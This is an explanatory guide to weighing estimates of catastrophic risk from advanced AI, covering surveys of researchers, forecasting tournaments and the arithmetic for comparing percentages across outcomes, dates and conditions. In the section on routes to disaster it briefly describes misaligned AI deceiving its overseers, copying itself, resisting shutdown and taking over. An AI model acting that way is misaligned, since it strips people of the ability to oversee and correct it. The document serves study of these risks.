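# How to weigh expert, official and campaign assessments of catastrophic risk from advanced AI

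## What is being estimated and how to put estimates on the same scale

Catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will kill a large share of humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. No such disaster has happened, so nobody can calculate the risk from past records, as actuaries do for house fires. Assessments are therefore judgements based on theory, experiments with current systems, comparisons with other technologies and, quite often, intuition. Many assessors express the result as a single percentage, informally called "p(doom)".

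Those percentages cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the company AMI Labs, calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put it at 99.99%; both appear in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. LeCun also called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many readers learned for the first time that AI researchers routinely exchange such estimates.

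Six kinds of assessor produce most of the judgements. AI researchers mostly give theirs in surveys. Forecasters answer precisely worded questions, often in tournaments. Some are superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts on short-range questions in any field. Scientific panels tend to write about evidence and capabilities. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, for example, finds that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, which is different from giving a probability of disaster by some later date. Governments assess the risk through advisers and testing institutes. AI companies speak through their executives and safety documents, sometimes without giving a figure. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) "It's not zero" about the risk of extinction. Campaign groups usually present the risk in support of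 a demand, such as a ban on certain systems.

### Outcomes and routes

Extinction, in which no humans remain alive, is the easiest outcome to define. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) includes in this category futures in which people survive but cannot escape a far worse state. One such future is disempowerment, a lasting state in which humans no longer control what happens to them.

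The forecasting studies in this report define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people alive within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses a threshold of roughly 10% of the world's population, but it counts people affected rather than deaths, and it reserves "catastrophic" for disasters from which civilisation could eventually recover.

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It can range from a program in one data centre that its owners cannot shut down to a machine takeover of the world. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI, distinguished loss of control from its consequences when he joined the company's board in September 2026. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence,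 meaning AI far beyond human ability, without more robust alignment, and he wrote that "most people could die" in that case.

Some of these outcomes include others, which gives an easy consistency check. A person's probability for extinction can't coherently exceed their probability for existential catastrophe, since every extinction is an existential catastrophe. This check doesn't work for disempowerment and global catastrophe, because either can happen without the other. Humans could lose control of their future without anyone dying, and an engineered pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to rebuild.

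Assessors consider three main routes to disaster, which Grey and Segerie sort by cause. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking power grids. In misalignment, the system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted, and it might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. In the third route, firms, armies and governments hand over decisions to AI because rivals who do so move faster, until humans have lost their influence, even if nobody intends harm and no system malfunctions. Growiec and Prettner treat the competitive pressure to hand over decisions as one of two reasons to expect an AI takeover, and add that extinction could follow at once or much later. Few estimates cover all three routes. Growiec and Prettner exclude misuse and accidents from their analysis and warn that the total risk is therefore larger.

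### Four things to ask of an estimate

An estimate means little until the reader knows which outcome it covers, by what date, on what condition, and whose number it is.

The choice of outcome alone can change an estimate several-fold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters judged threats to humanity. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of global catastrophe from all causes by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differ about twofold on catastrophe but sixfold on extinction, so quoting only one outcome can make them seem closer together or further apart. One person's estimates can vary in the same way. In 2023 Christiano gave about a 20% chance of an AI takeover,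 but about a 50% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and newspapers reported the 50% figure.

Sometimes the speaker doesn't define the outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That could mean extinction, a permanent dictatorship or perhaps something milder, so his estimate can't be converted into a probability of any one of them.

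Retellings of a risk estimate can drop its time frame or change it. According to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose early work underlies modern AI, gave a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. Both Axios articles on the September 2026 panic give the percentages but omit the thirty years. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported Coxon and put his own estimate of that risk above 10% over the coming ten years. Coxon had written, without giving a percentage, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon.

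The conditions on an estimate are the easiest part to miss, because people often leave them unstated. A researcher who has spent years imagining superintelligence may answer every question as though it were coming. Growiec and Prettner separate p(doom), the overall probability, from p(doom | TAI), the probability once transformative AI exists, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Two people may give very different estimates because one is giving the overall probability and the other the conditional one.

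One person's guess and a group's average deserve different treatment, and the kind of average also matters. Suppose nine people say 2% and a tenth says 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%, but the mean is 10.8%. Real surveys show a similar gap. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%. Both are correct summaries, but the median describes a typical respondent, while the mean gives weight to a worried minority.

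One person can give two estimates of the same risk. In June 2024 Hinton put his independent impression at more than 50% and his all-things-considered view, which allows for the opinions of people who disagree with him, at 10–20%. Averaging the lower figure with the views of LeCun and others counts their views twice, because Hinton has already lowered his estimate to account for them. He told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

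### Turning conditional estimates into unconditional ones

Write A for the condition, say that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, and D for the disaster. The probability of D is then

P(D) = P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | not A) × P(not A)

where P(D | A) means the probability of D if A is true. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety for the British government, gives 50% on condition that superintelligence arrives. A reader who thinks superintelligence by 2050 is 40% likely, and who puts the risk of an AI disaster without it at 1%, gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 21%. A reader who is 80% sure of superintelligence by 2050 gets about 40%. (Irving's condition has no deadline for the disaster itself, so both results cover disasters that might strike after 2050.)

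The formula is just as useful in reverse. Two people can both put the risk of disaster at 5% for different reasons (for simplicity, this example ignores any risk without superintelligence). One thinks superintelligence is 10% likely to arrive, with a 50% chance of disaster if it does. The other thinks it is 50% likely to arrive, with a 10% chance of disaster if it does. If superintelligence appears next year, the first person should raise their estimate to 50% and the second to 10% to be consistent. This difference matters more than their shared 5% estimate when AI is progressing quickly.

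Some estimates are built from a chain of conditions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument for an AI takeover into premises, estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. By May 2022 he put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. This method lets readers see which premises they disagree with, which a single percentage does not. Carlsmith himself pointed out two weaknesses. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the product. Five premises at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%. Such a catastrophe could also happen without every premise being true, so the product is a lower bound even for the one route he studied.

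Every estimate is also conditional on the argument behind it being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point about scientific calculations of very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), using the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. If a calculation gives a one-in-a-million risk, there may still be a one-in-a-thousand chance that its reasoning is flawed, and the risk may be 1% in that case. The total risk would then be about 11 in a million, of which about 10 come from the possibility of error.

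The same reasoning applies to very high estimates, though Ord and colleagues wrote about very low ones. To hold 99.99%, Yampolskiy needs almost complete confidence in his argument that people cannot control superintelligence. If there is a 5% chance that the argument fails, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total drops to about 95%. That is still terrifying, but the chance of survival has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 22. A modest doubt about the reasoning changes extreme estimates in either direction the most, at least in proportion.

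### Turning one date into another

To compare a ten-year figure with a figure for 2100, the simplest method is to assume the same risk every year. If p is the probability over t years, the probability over T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years implies about 1.05% a year, which accumulates to 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. Conversely, a 25% risk by 2100 implies a ten-year risk of 1 − 0.75^(10/74), or about 4%. So someone who says "10% in the next decade" is giving a risk estimate more than twice as high as someone who says "25% this century", even though 25% is the larger number.

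On the same assumption, Hinton's 10–20% over three decades comes to roughly 3–7% per decade, and Carlsmith's figure of over 10% between 2022 and 2070 comes to over 2% per decade. Chen's change of date is also a large error, because putting 10% into the little over four years between September 2026 and the end of 2030 more than doubles the yearly risk that Hubinger's words imply.

But hardly anyone who worries about AI believes the yearly risk is constant. Most expect the danger to cluster around the arrival of very capable systems. They think earlier systems cannot do enough harm, and that the yearly risk falls afterwards because either disaster has struck or people have found some way to keep the systems safe. Someone with this view might put the risk at 10% over ten years and 12% by 2100, not the 54% that a constant yearly risk would imply.

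If the danger does belong to the transition, and follows arrival fairly quickly, a better approximation is

P(disaster by a date) ≈ P(arrival by that date) × P(disaster | arrival)

Estimates of near-term risk depend heavily on when transformative AI is expected to arrive. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20% once it exists. One is 75% sure that it will arrive within ten years and 95% sure that it will arrive by 2100, which gives a risk of 15% for the decade and 19% for the century. The other puts the chance of arrival at 15% within ten years and 90% by 2100, which gives 3% and 18%. Their estimates differ fivefold for the decade but by only one percentage point for the century. Actual forecasts of arrival also vary widely, with those that Growiec and Prettner collect ranging from 2027 to 2047.

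Actual forecasts show how badly the constant-rate method can fail. In a follow-up to its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, for long structured discussions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group gave a 25% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. The groups also estimated the chance of a broader set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including the loss of half the human population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

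If the yearly risk of extinction stayed constant, the worried group's estimate of 25% by 2100 would rise to about 98% over the millennium. They gave only 40%, even for a wider range of disasters, so they must think that most of the danger comes early. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.1% to a little over 1%. They gave 30% for the wider range, so the figures for 2100 alone would make them look unconcerned. The wider range presumably explains part of the sceptics' increase, but Karger also took the answers to show that the two groups disagree strongly about when AI becomes dangerous.

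The constant-rate conversion is most useful as a first check for numbers that sound alike but imply very different yearly risks. When an assessor gives figures for more than one date, those figures should replace it.

### Percentages and odds

Even an estimate with a clear outcome, date and condition can depend on how people are asked for it. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it surveyed 912 college graduates on the same risks that the tournament covered. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. These figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38% and 1%) and its domain experts (3% and 6%).

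The researchers then surveyed the same pool of people with a different form. It first gave the odds of ten events, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which was 600,000 times lower than the earlier AI figure.

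The form's format and examples had changed at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the 600,000-fold drop. The format probably contributed something. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", so someone with a fixed, vague sense that the danger is low may give a smaller probability when answering in odds. But that effect seems too weak to explain such a large drop, and the examples seem more likely to be the main cause. When the institute later removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only "as unlikely as your scale allows".

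Examples can also improve a guess. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million, then about 1 in 70,000 after hearing the odds for lightning. Karger put the answer at around 1 in 50,000. That question had a known answer, but the chance of human extinction from AI does not. The experiment shows that most respondents had no stable number in mind, so it doesn't establish either 1 in 30 million or 2% as the public's true belief.

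It is more important to know whether the odds form also lowers experts' estimates, but as of Karger's September 2024 interview the institute had not tried it on experts or superforecasters. There is reason to expect a smaller effect, since many experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters handle probabilities all the time, but it could still be large. If the odds form cut the experts' 3% by a factor of ten, a tiny fraction of the drop among the public, their estimate would be 0.3%, slightly below the one superforecasters gave as a percentage.

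Estimates given only in words are even harder to compare. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI-caused extinction and, by his paraphrase, put the chance at "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Ibrahim's "not zero" could mean 15% or one in a billion.

Readers compare small risks poorly when the denominators differ, as in "1 in 33" and "1 in 263", so it helps to restate them as counts out of the same total. The tournament's medians for AI-caused extinction become 300 in 10,000 for experts and 38 in 10,000 for superforecasters.

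### Five estimates and their gaps

The table applies the four questions to five figures as news reports or the institute stated them. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, appears because journalists quote his figure so often.

| Estimate | Outcome | Date | Condition | Whose number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10%, in Outlook India | All humans killed by AI | Within a decade | Not stated | One person's |
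| Amodei, 25%, in Axios | Vague: things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | One person's |
| Musk, around 20%, in Axios | Not stated beyond "p(doom)" | Not stated | Not stated | One person's |
| Hinton, 10–20%, in The Conversation | Extinction | Within three decades; missing from later reports | Not stated | One person's, adjusted for other people's views |
| Tournament experts, 3%, in Rodriguez and Harris | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | Median of a group, from 2022 |

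## What surveys of AI researchers show

In January 2024 many newspapers reported that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from a survey, so it depends on whom the organisers invited, who answered, what they were asked and in what order. Changing any of these can shift the result a lot, even if no researcher changes their mind.

That survey, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, is still the main baseline for researchers' opinions, and its organisers published enough detail for outsiders to check most of its weak points. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025.

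### Whom AI Impacts asked

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. AI Impacts offered participants $50 for about 15 minutes' work. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about risk.

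The results can therefore represent people who publish AI research, few of whom specialise in its dangers. Only about 10% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The sample omits company researchers who publish nothing. It also omits the main conferences on AI ethics, as Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

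### Four versions of the question

Every respondent got a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines would one day exist, respondents had to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each respondent also got a more direct question, picked at random from three.

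| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
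| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

None of the four is about extinction alone, so "a 5% chance of extinction" misreports all of them. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

Respondents also gave a higher probability to disaster from an inability to control AI than to disaster from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and should be less likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between groups of this size (the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors). The 2022 edition showed the same pattern, with medians of 10% for inability to control AI and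 5% for AI advances in general. The estimates were probably higher when the question named a cause because that made the disaster easier to imagine.

The long-run question has the lowest mean of the four, even though its outcome is at least as broad as the others and respondents could assume that very powerful AI would arrive. The format may explain this, since respondents had to take every point they gave to disaster from one of the other outcomes.

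Wording had even larger effects on the survey's forecasts of AI progress. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about all occupations instead, which sounds almost the same, the date was 2116. Respondents who named a year for a given probability expected the tasks milestone in 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34. The survey supports the claim that the typical respondent gave disaster a 5–10% chance, but nothing more precise.

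### Why the mean is so far above the median

For the broadest extinction question, the mean is over three times the median of 5%. Answers can be at most 5 points below the median but up to 95 points above it, so high answers can raise the mean much more than low answers can reduce it.

AI researchers are divided, and the published figures show roughly how large the worried group is. The median answer was 5%, so the half of respondents who gave 5% or less contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half must account for at least 13.7 points, so their average answer was 27% or more. The middle half of all answers spans 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more.

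The mean can also change when the median doesn't. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and campaigners have used the 48% figure. A journalist could truthfully have reported that concern had fallen by about a third, using the mean, or that it hadn't changed, using the median.

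### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the answers alone establish very little about the views of the whole group. On the broadest extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7%, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower probability, to 92%, if they would all have given at least 10%.

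The useful question is how strongly opinion must have affected participation to overturn the result. If s is the share of respondents with some view, and t is the true share among everyone invited, then people with that view must have answered

k = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)]

times as often as people without it. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. For the true share to be only 30%, the worried researchers must have been 3.2 times as likely to answer as the rest.

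Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. None of these gaps is close to a factor of three. Views about risk could have affected who answered more than job or gender did, but the invitation was vague and gave people little to react to.

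Mitchell suspected that the survey would attract junior people, who get less email and are keener to have their voices heard. The citation figures support her suspicion, but the skew toward junior people barely affects the result. Among respondents with over 10,000 citations, 56% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, almost the same as the 58% overall. Among those with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%.

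Some people did refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that such refusals are probably rare, because only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who started reached the end. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve used it, and two mentioned feared consequences of such research. Grace thinks this suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks the real figure is lower. Even if it were 10%, and all of those people would have answered 0%, the share giving at least 5% would drop only from 58% to 53%, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the people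 who answered.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so a small group of committed worriers cannot be the source of the survey's overall median.

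However, in 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers from two of the same conferences about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to the review of earlier surveys by Grace and colleagues. Participation bias may well have moved the 2023 figures by a few points, but it seems unlikely to have created most of the concern.

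### Objections to the questions themselves

Dietterich's main complaint was that many of the survey's questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that when respondents have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. This objection is fair for the long-run question, which yields a conditional estimate that reporters may quote as an overall one, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which don't include that assumption.

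Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that respondents had to speculate about extinction without knowing the mechanism, the AI's abilities or the date. His objection has merit, because the one version of the question that specified a mechanism produced the highest numbers. But researchers with a specific mechanism in mind might have given even higher answers, so the vagueness makes the figures less reliable but doesn't show that they are too high.

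Other critics pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. Grace answers that she can easily find funding for this kind of work, so she has little reason to please any funder. She adds that it would make no sense to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then put the bias back in. That is a good reply to the charge of slanted results, but it doesn't address the subtler effect that funders who worry about extinction tend to pay for surveys about it. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey ought to ask about extinction.

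Researchers who answer "5%" may not mean it literally either, since college graduates gave far lower estimates on a Forecasting Research Institute form that listed the odds of rare events than on one that asked for a percentage. Grace argues that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. But the graduates' median on the percentage form was also above 1%, so rounding alone doesn't explain their higher answers. Her stronger argument is that if thinking harder about rare events lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts should give lower ones, and theirs are somewhat higher. However, they may have thought about the subject more because they were already worried.

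### The University College London survey

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers on a preprint server to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,718 of these respondents answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

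The title of the team's own summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, goes further than the survey question allows. Each respondent could name only one worry, and a person's greatest worry need not be their only one. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and regards a flood of AI misinformation as certain can sincerely write "misinformation". If the people in the two surveys held the same views, at least 94% of those who gave disaster a chance of 5% or more would have named some other worry.

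The AI Impacts survey contains evidence that researchers think this way. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 respondents eleven possible problems and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share choosing "extreme" concern alone.

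The 3.4% share for existential risk excludes "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. Together the three make up as much as 8.4% of the replies, close to misinformation in third place. The true total may be lower, because one reply can fall into more than one category, and someone who worries about alignment isn't necessarily thinking of a catastrophe. Even the most common of the 51 categories reached only 10.6%, so the 3.4% share is weaker evidence that researchers dismiss existential risk than it first appears.

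Even so, the UCL result is a reason to be a little less confident in the 5%. A 5% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of about 400 million lives, and someone who firmly believed that might be expected to name it first. Perhaps many researchers are unsure of their 5% and would abandon it under questioning. Or perhaps, like most people, they worry about what is near and likely and seldom multiply probabilities by deaths. To find out, someone would have to ask the same researchers both questions and then have them explain their answers.

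O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the AI Impacts survey. They write that it "was framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings", because it treats researchers as having special access to the future and asks them for probabilities, which hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks are. They also note that the organisation that ran it focuses on existential risk. The complaint about hidden uncertainty seems only partly fair, since Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who expected more good than harm, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

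The two teams disagree less about prediction than their dispute suggests. The UCL team says the value of its answers "lay not in their predictive power", and Grace calls hers rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis. She argues that they are worth asking for because governments rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology. The answers also disprove the claim, which she says was once common, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

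The UCL survey has the weaker sample of the two. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who opened the survey, but the 4,260 respondents whose answers the team analysed are about 4% of those invited. The team didn't pay respondents and reports no comparison of people who answered with people who didn't, as AI Impacts points out. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. The survey's advantage is that it asked an open question, so no list of dangers prompted the replies.

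### A survey of people who were already worried

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the fields of existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in most versions of the AI Impacts question.

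The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, since the summit question covered disasters from any cause. But the main reason for the gap is surely who was invited. People who think the risk is negligible rarely build a career on reducing it, and nobody would invite them to such a meeting as leaders of the field. The organisers warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take these risks seriously.

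Selecting who attends a meeting can raise the group's median estimate of risk without anyone learning anything new about AI. In the 2023 survey, one in ten respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, so a meeting of only those people would report a median of at least 25%. The summit's attendees may still be right, and some may have joined the field because they understood the problem earlier than others did. But we can't infer from their median what a typical expert would conclude after studying the evidence, because most of the people who studied it and came away unworried did not attend.

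Question order may have affected the answers too. Some attendees answered after reading the summit's programme and essays by other attendees. AI Impacts varied the order, so about half of its respondents considered everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Its anonymised data are public, so anyone can check whether the two halves answered differently.

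### Has opinion shifted since 2023?

The AI Impacts figures above are more than three years old, and the UCL answers are more than two years old. In November, Sandle (2026) reported a newer result in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

The nearest earlier figure is lower. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Three years of rapid advances could easily have turned that 35% into a majority. But respondents in 2023 had no option to stop development, and they had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. Without that assumption,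 the 2023 figure might have been lower, because a common objection to slowing down is that less careful rivals would get ahead. Calling this a trend would require the 2026 survey's own report, with its exact question, list of invitees and response rate.

Researchers' preferences about the speed of AI development are not a reliable guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher may want to slow down to protect jobs while thinking extinction absurd, and another may put the risk at 20% but oppose a slowdown because they think it would fail.

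The clearest way to test whether researchers' estimates have shifted would be to repeat the 2023 questions with the same kind of sample. AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024 with almost identical questions, and its results were listed as "coming soon" in Grace's FAQ. They should show whether estimates changed between 2023 and 2024, but they don't cover the two years since.

### A checklist for the next survey

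1. Find out where the organisers got their list of names. If people got onto it by working on AI risk, or by campaigning against such work, the average mostly reflects the list.
2. Divide the number of answers analysed by the number of invitations. Organisers count "responses" in different ways, and some include people who only opened the first page.
3. Use the formula for k to see how much more often worried people must have answered to overturn the result. A factor of 1.3 is easy to believe, and a factor of 5 needs evidence.
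4. Read the question in full and note the outcome, the cause, the deadline and anything respondents had to assume. If the organisers tried several wordings, look at all of the results.
5. Check what respondents read or answered just before the question.
6. Look for the median, the mean and the share above some threshold such as 10%. If a report gives only one of them, ask how the others would change the story.
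7. When researchers have sorted open answers into categories, add up the neighbouring ones before deciding that hardly anyone mentioned a topic.
8. Compare two years only if the organisers put the same question to the same kind of people.

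## What forecasting tournaments show

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for four months, from June to October 2022, whereas the AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes to fill in. Tournament participants wrote down the reasons for their probabilities, read other people's reasons, argued about them in teams, and could change their answers along the way. If survey answers are quick guesses, a tournament should show which estimates people still give after long thought.

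Tournament questions have to be precise enough that a stranger could later decide whether the event happened. In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after answers closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. With a vaguer question, such as whether governments would "crack down on AI", every forecaster could have claimed to be right.

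Precise questions also let organisers reward accuracy, since they can score each forecast once the outcome is known. That doesn't help with a question about 2100, and it helps even less with extinction, which would leave nobody to score the forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed scoring people instead on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. A participant who expects the superforecasters' median to be 1% writes 1%, and the organisers can check that as soon as the superforecasters have answered. The method rewards people for understanding how others reason, but it can't expose an error that the whole group shares, because correctly predicting a mistaken consensus still earns full marks.

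### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in roughly equal numbers. They answered alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading a summary of another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill.

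On AI, the two groups ended far apart. The median domain expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe (killing at least a tenth of humanity) by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives its implied chance that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. This is roughly 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, though medians don't divide exactly. The groups hardly differed on that point, so most of their disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe in the first place.

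Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views", even though participants could earn money by persuading others. They find this puzzling if the participants were only after the truth. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about events so distant that they won't face the embarrassment of being wrong. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so short-range accuracy doesn't show which group to believe either.

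The experts who stayed to the end may have been unusual, since 51% of those who started dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who spend four months on questions about extinction probably take the subject more seriously than colleagues who leave.

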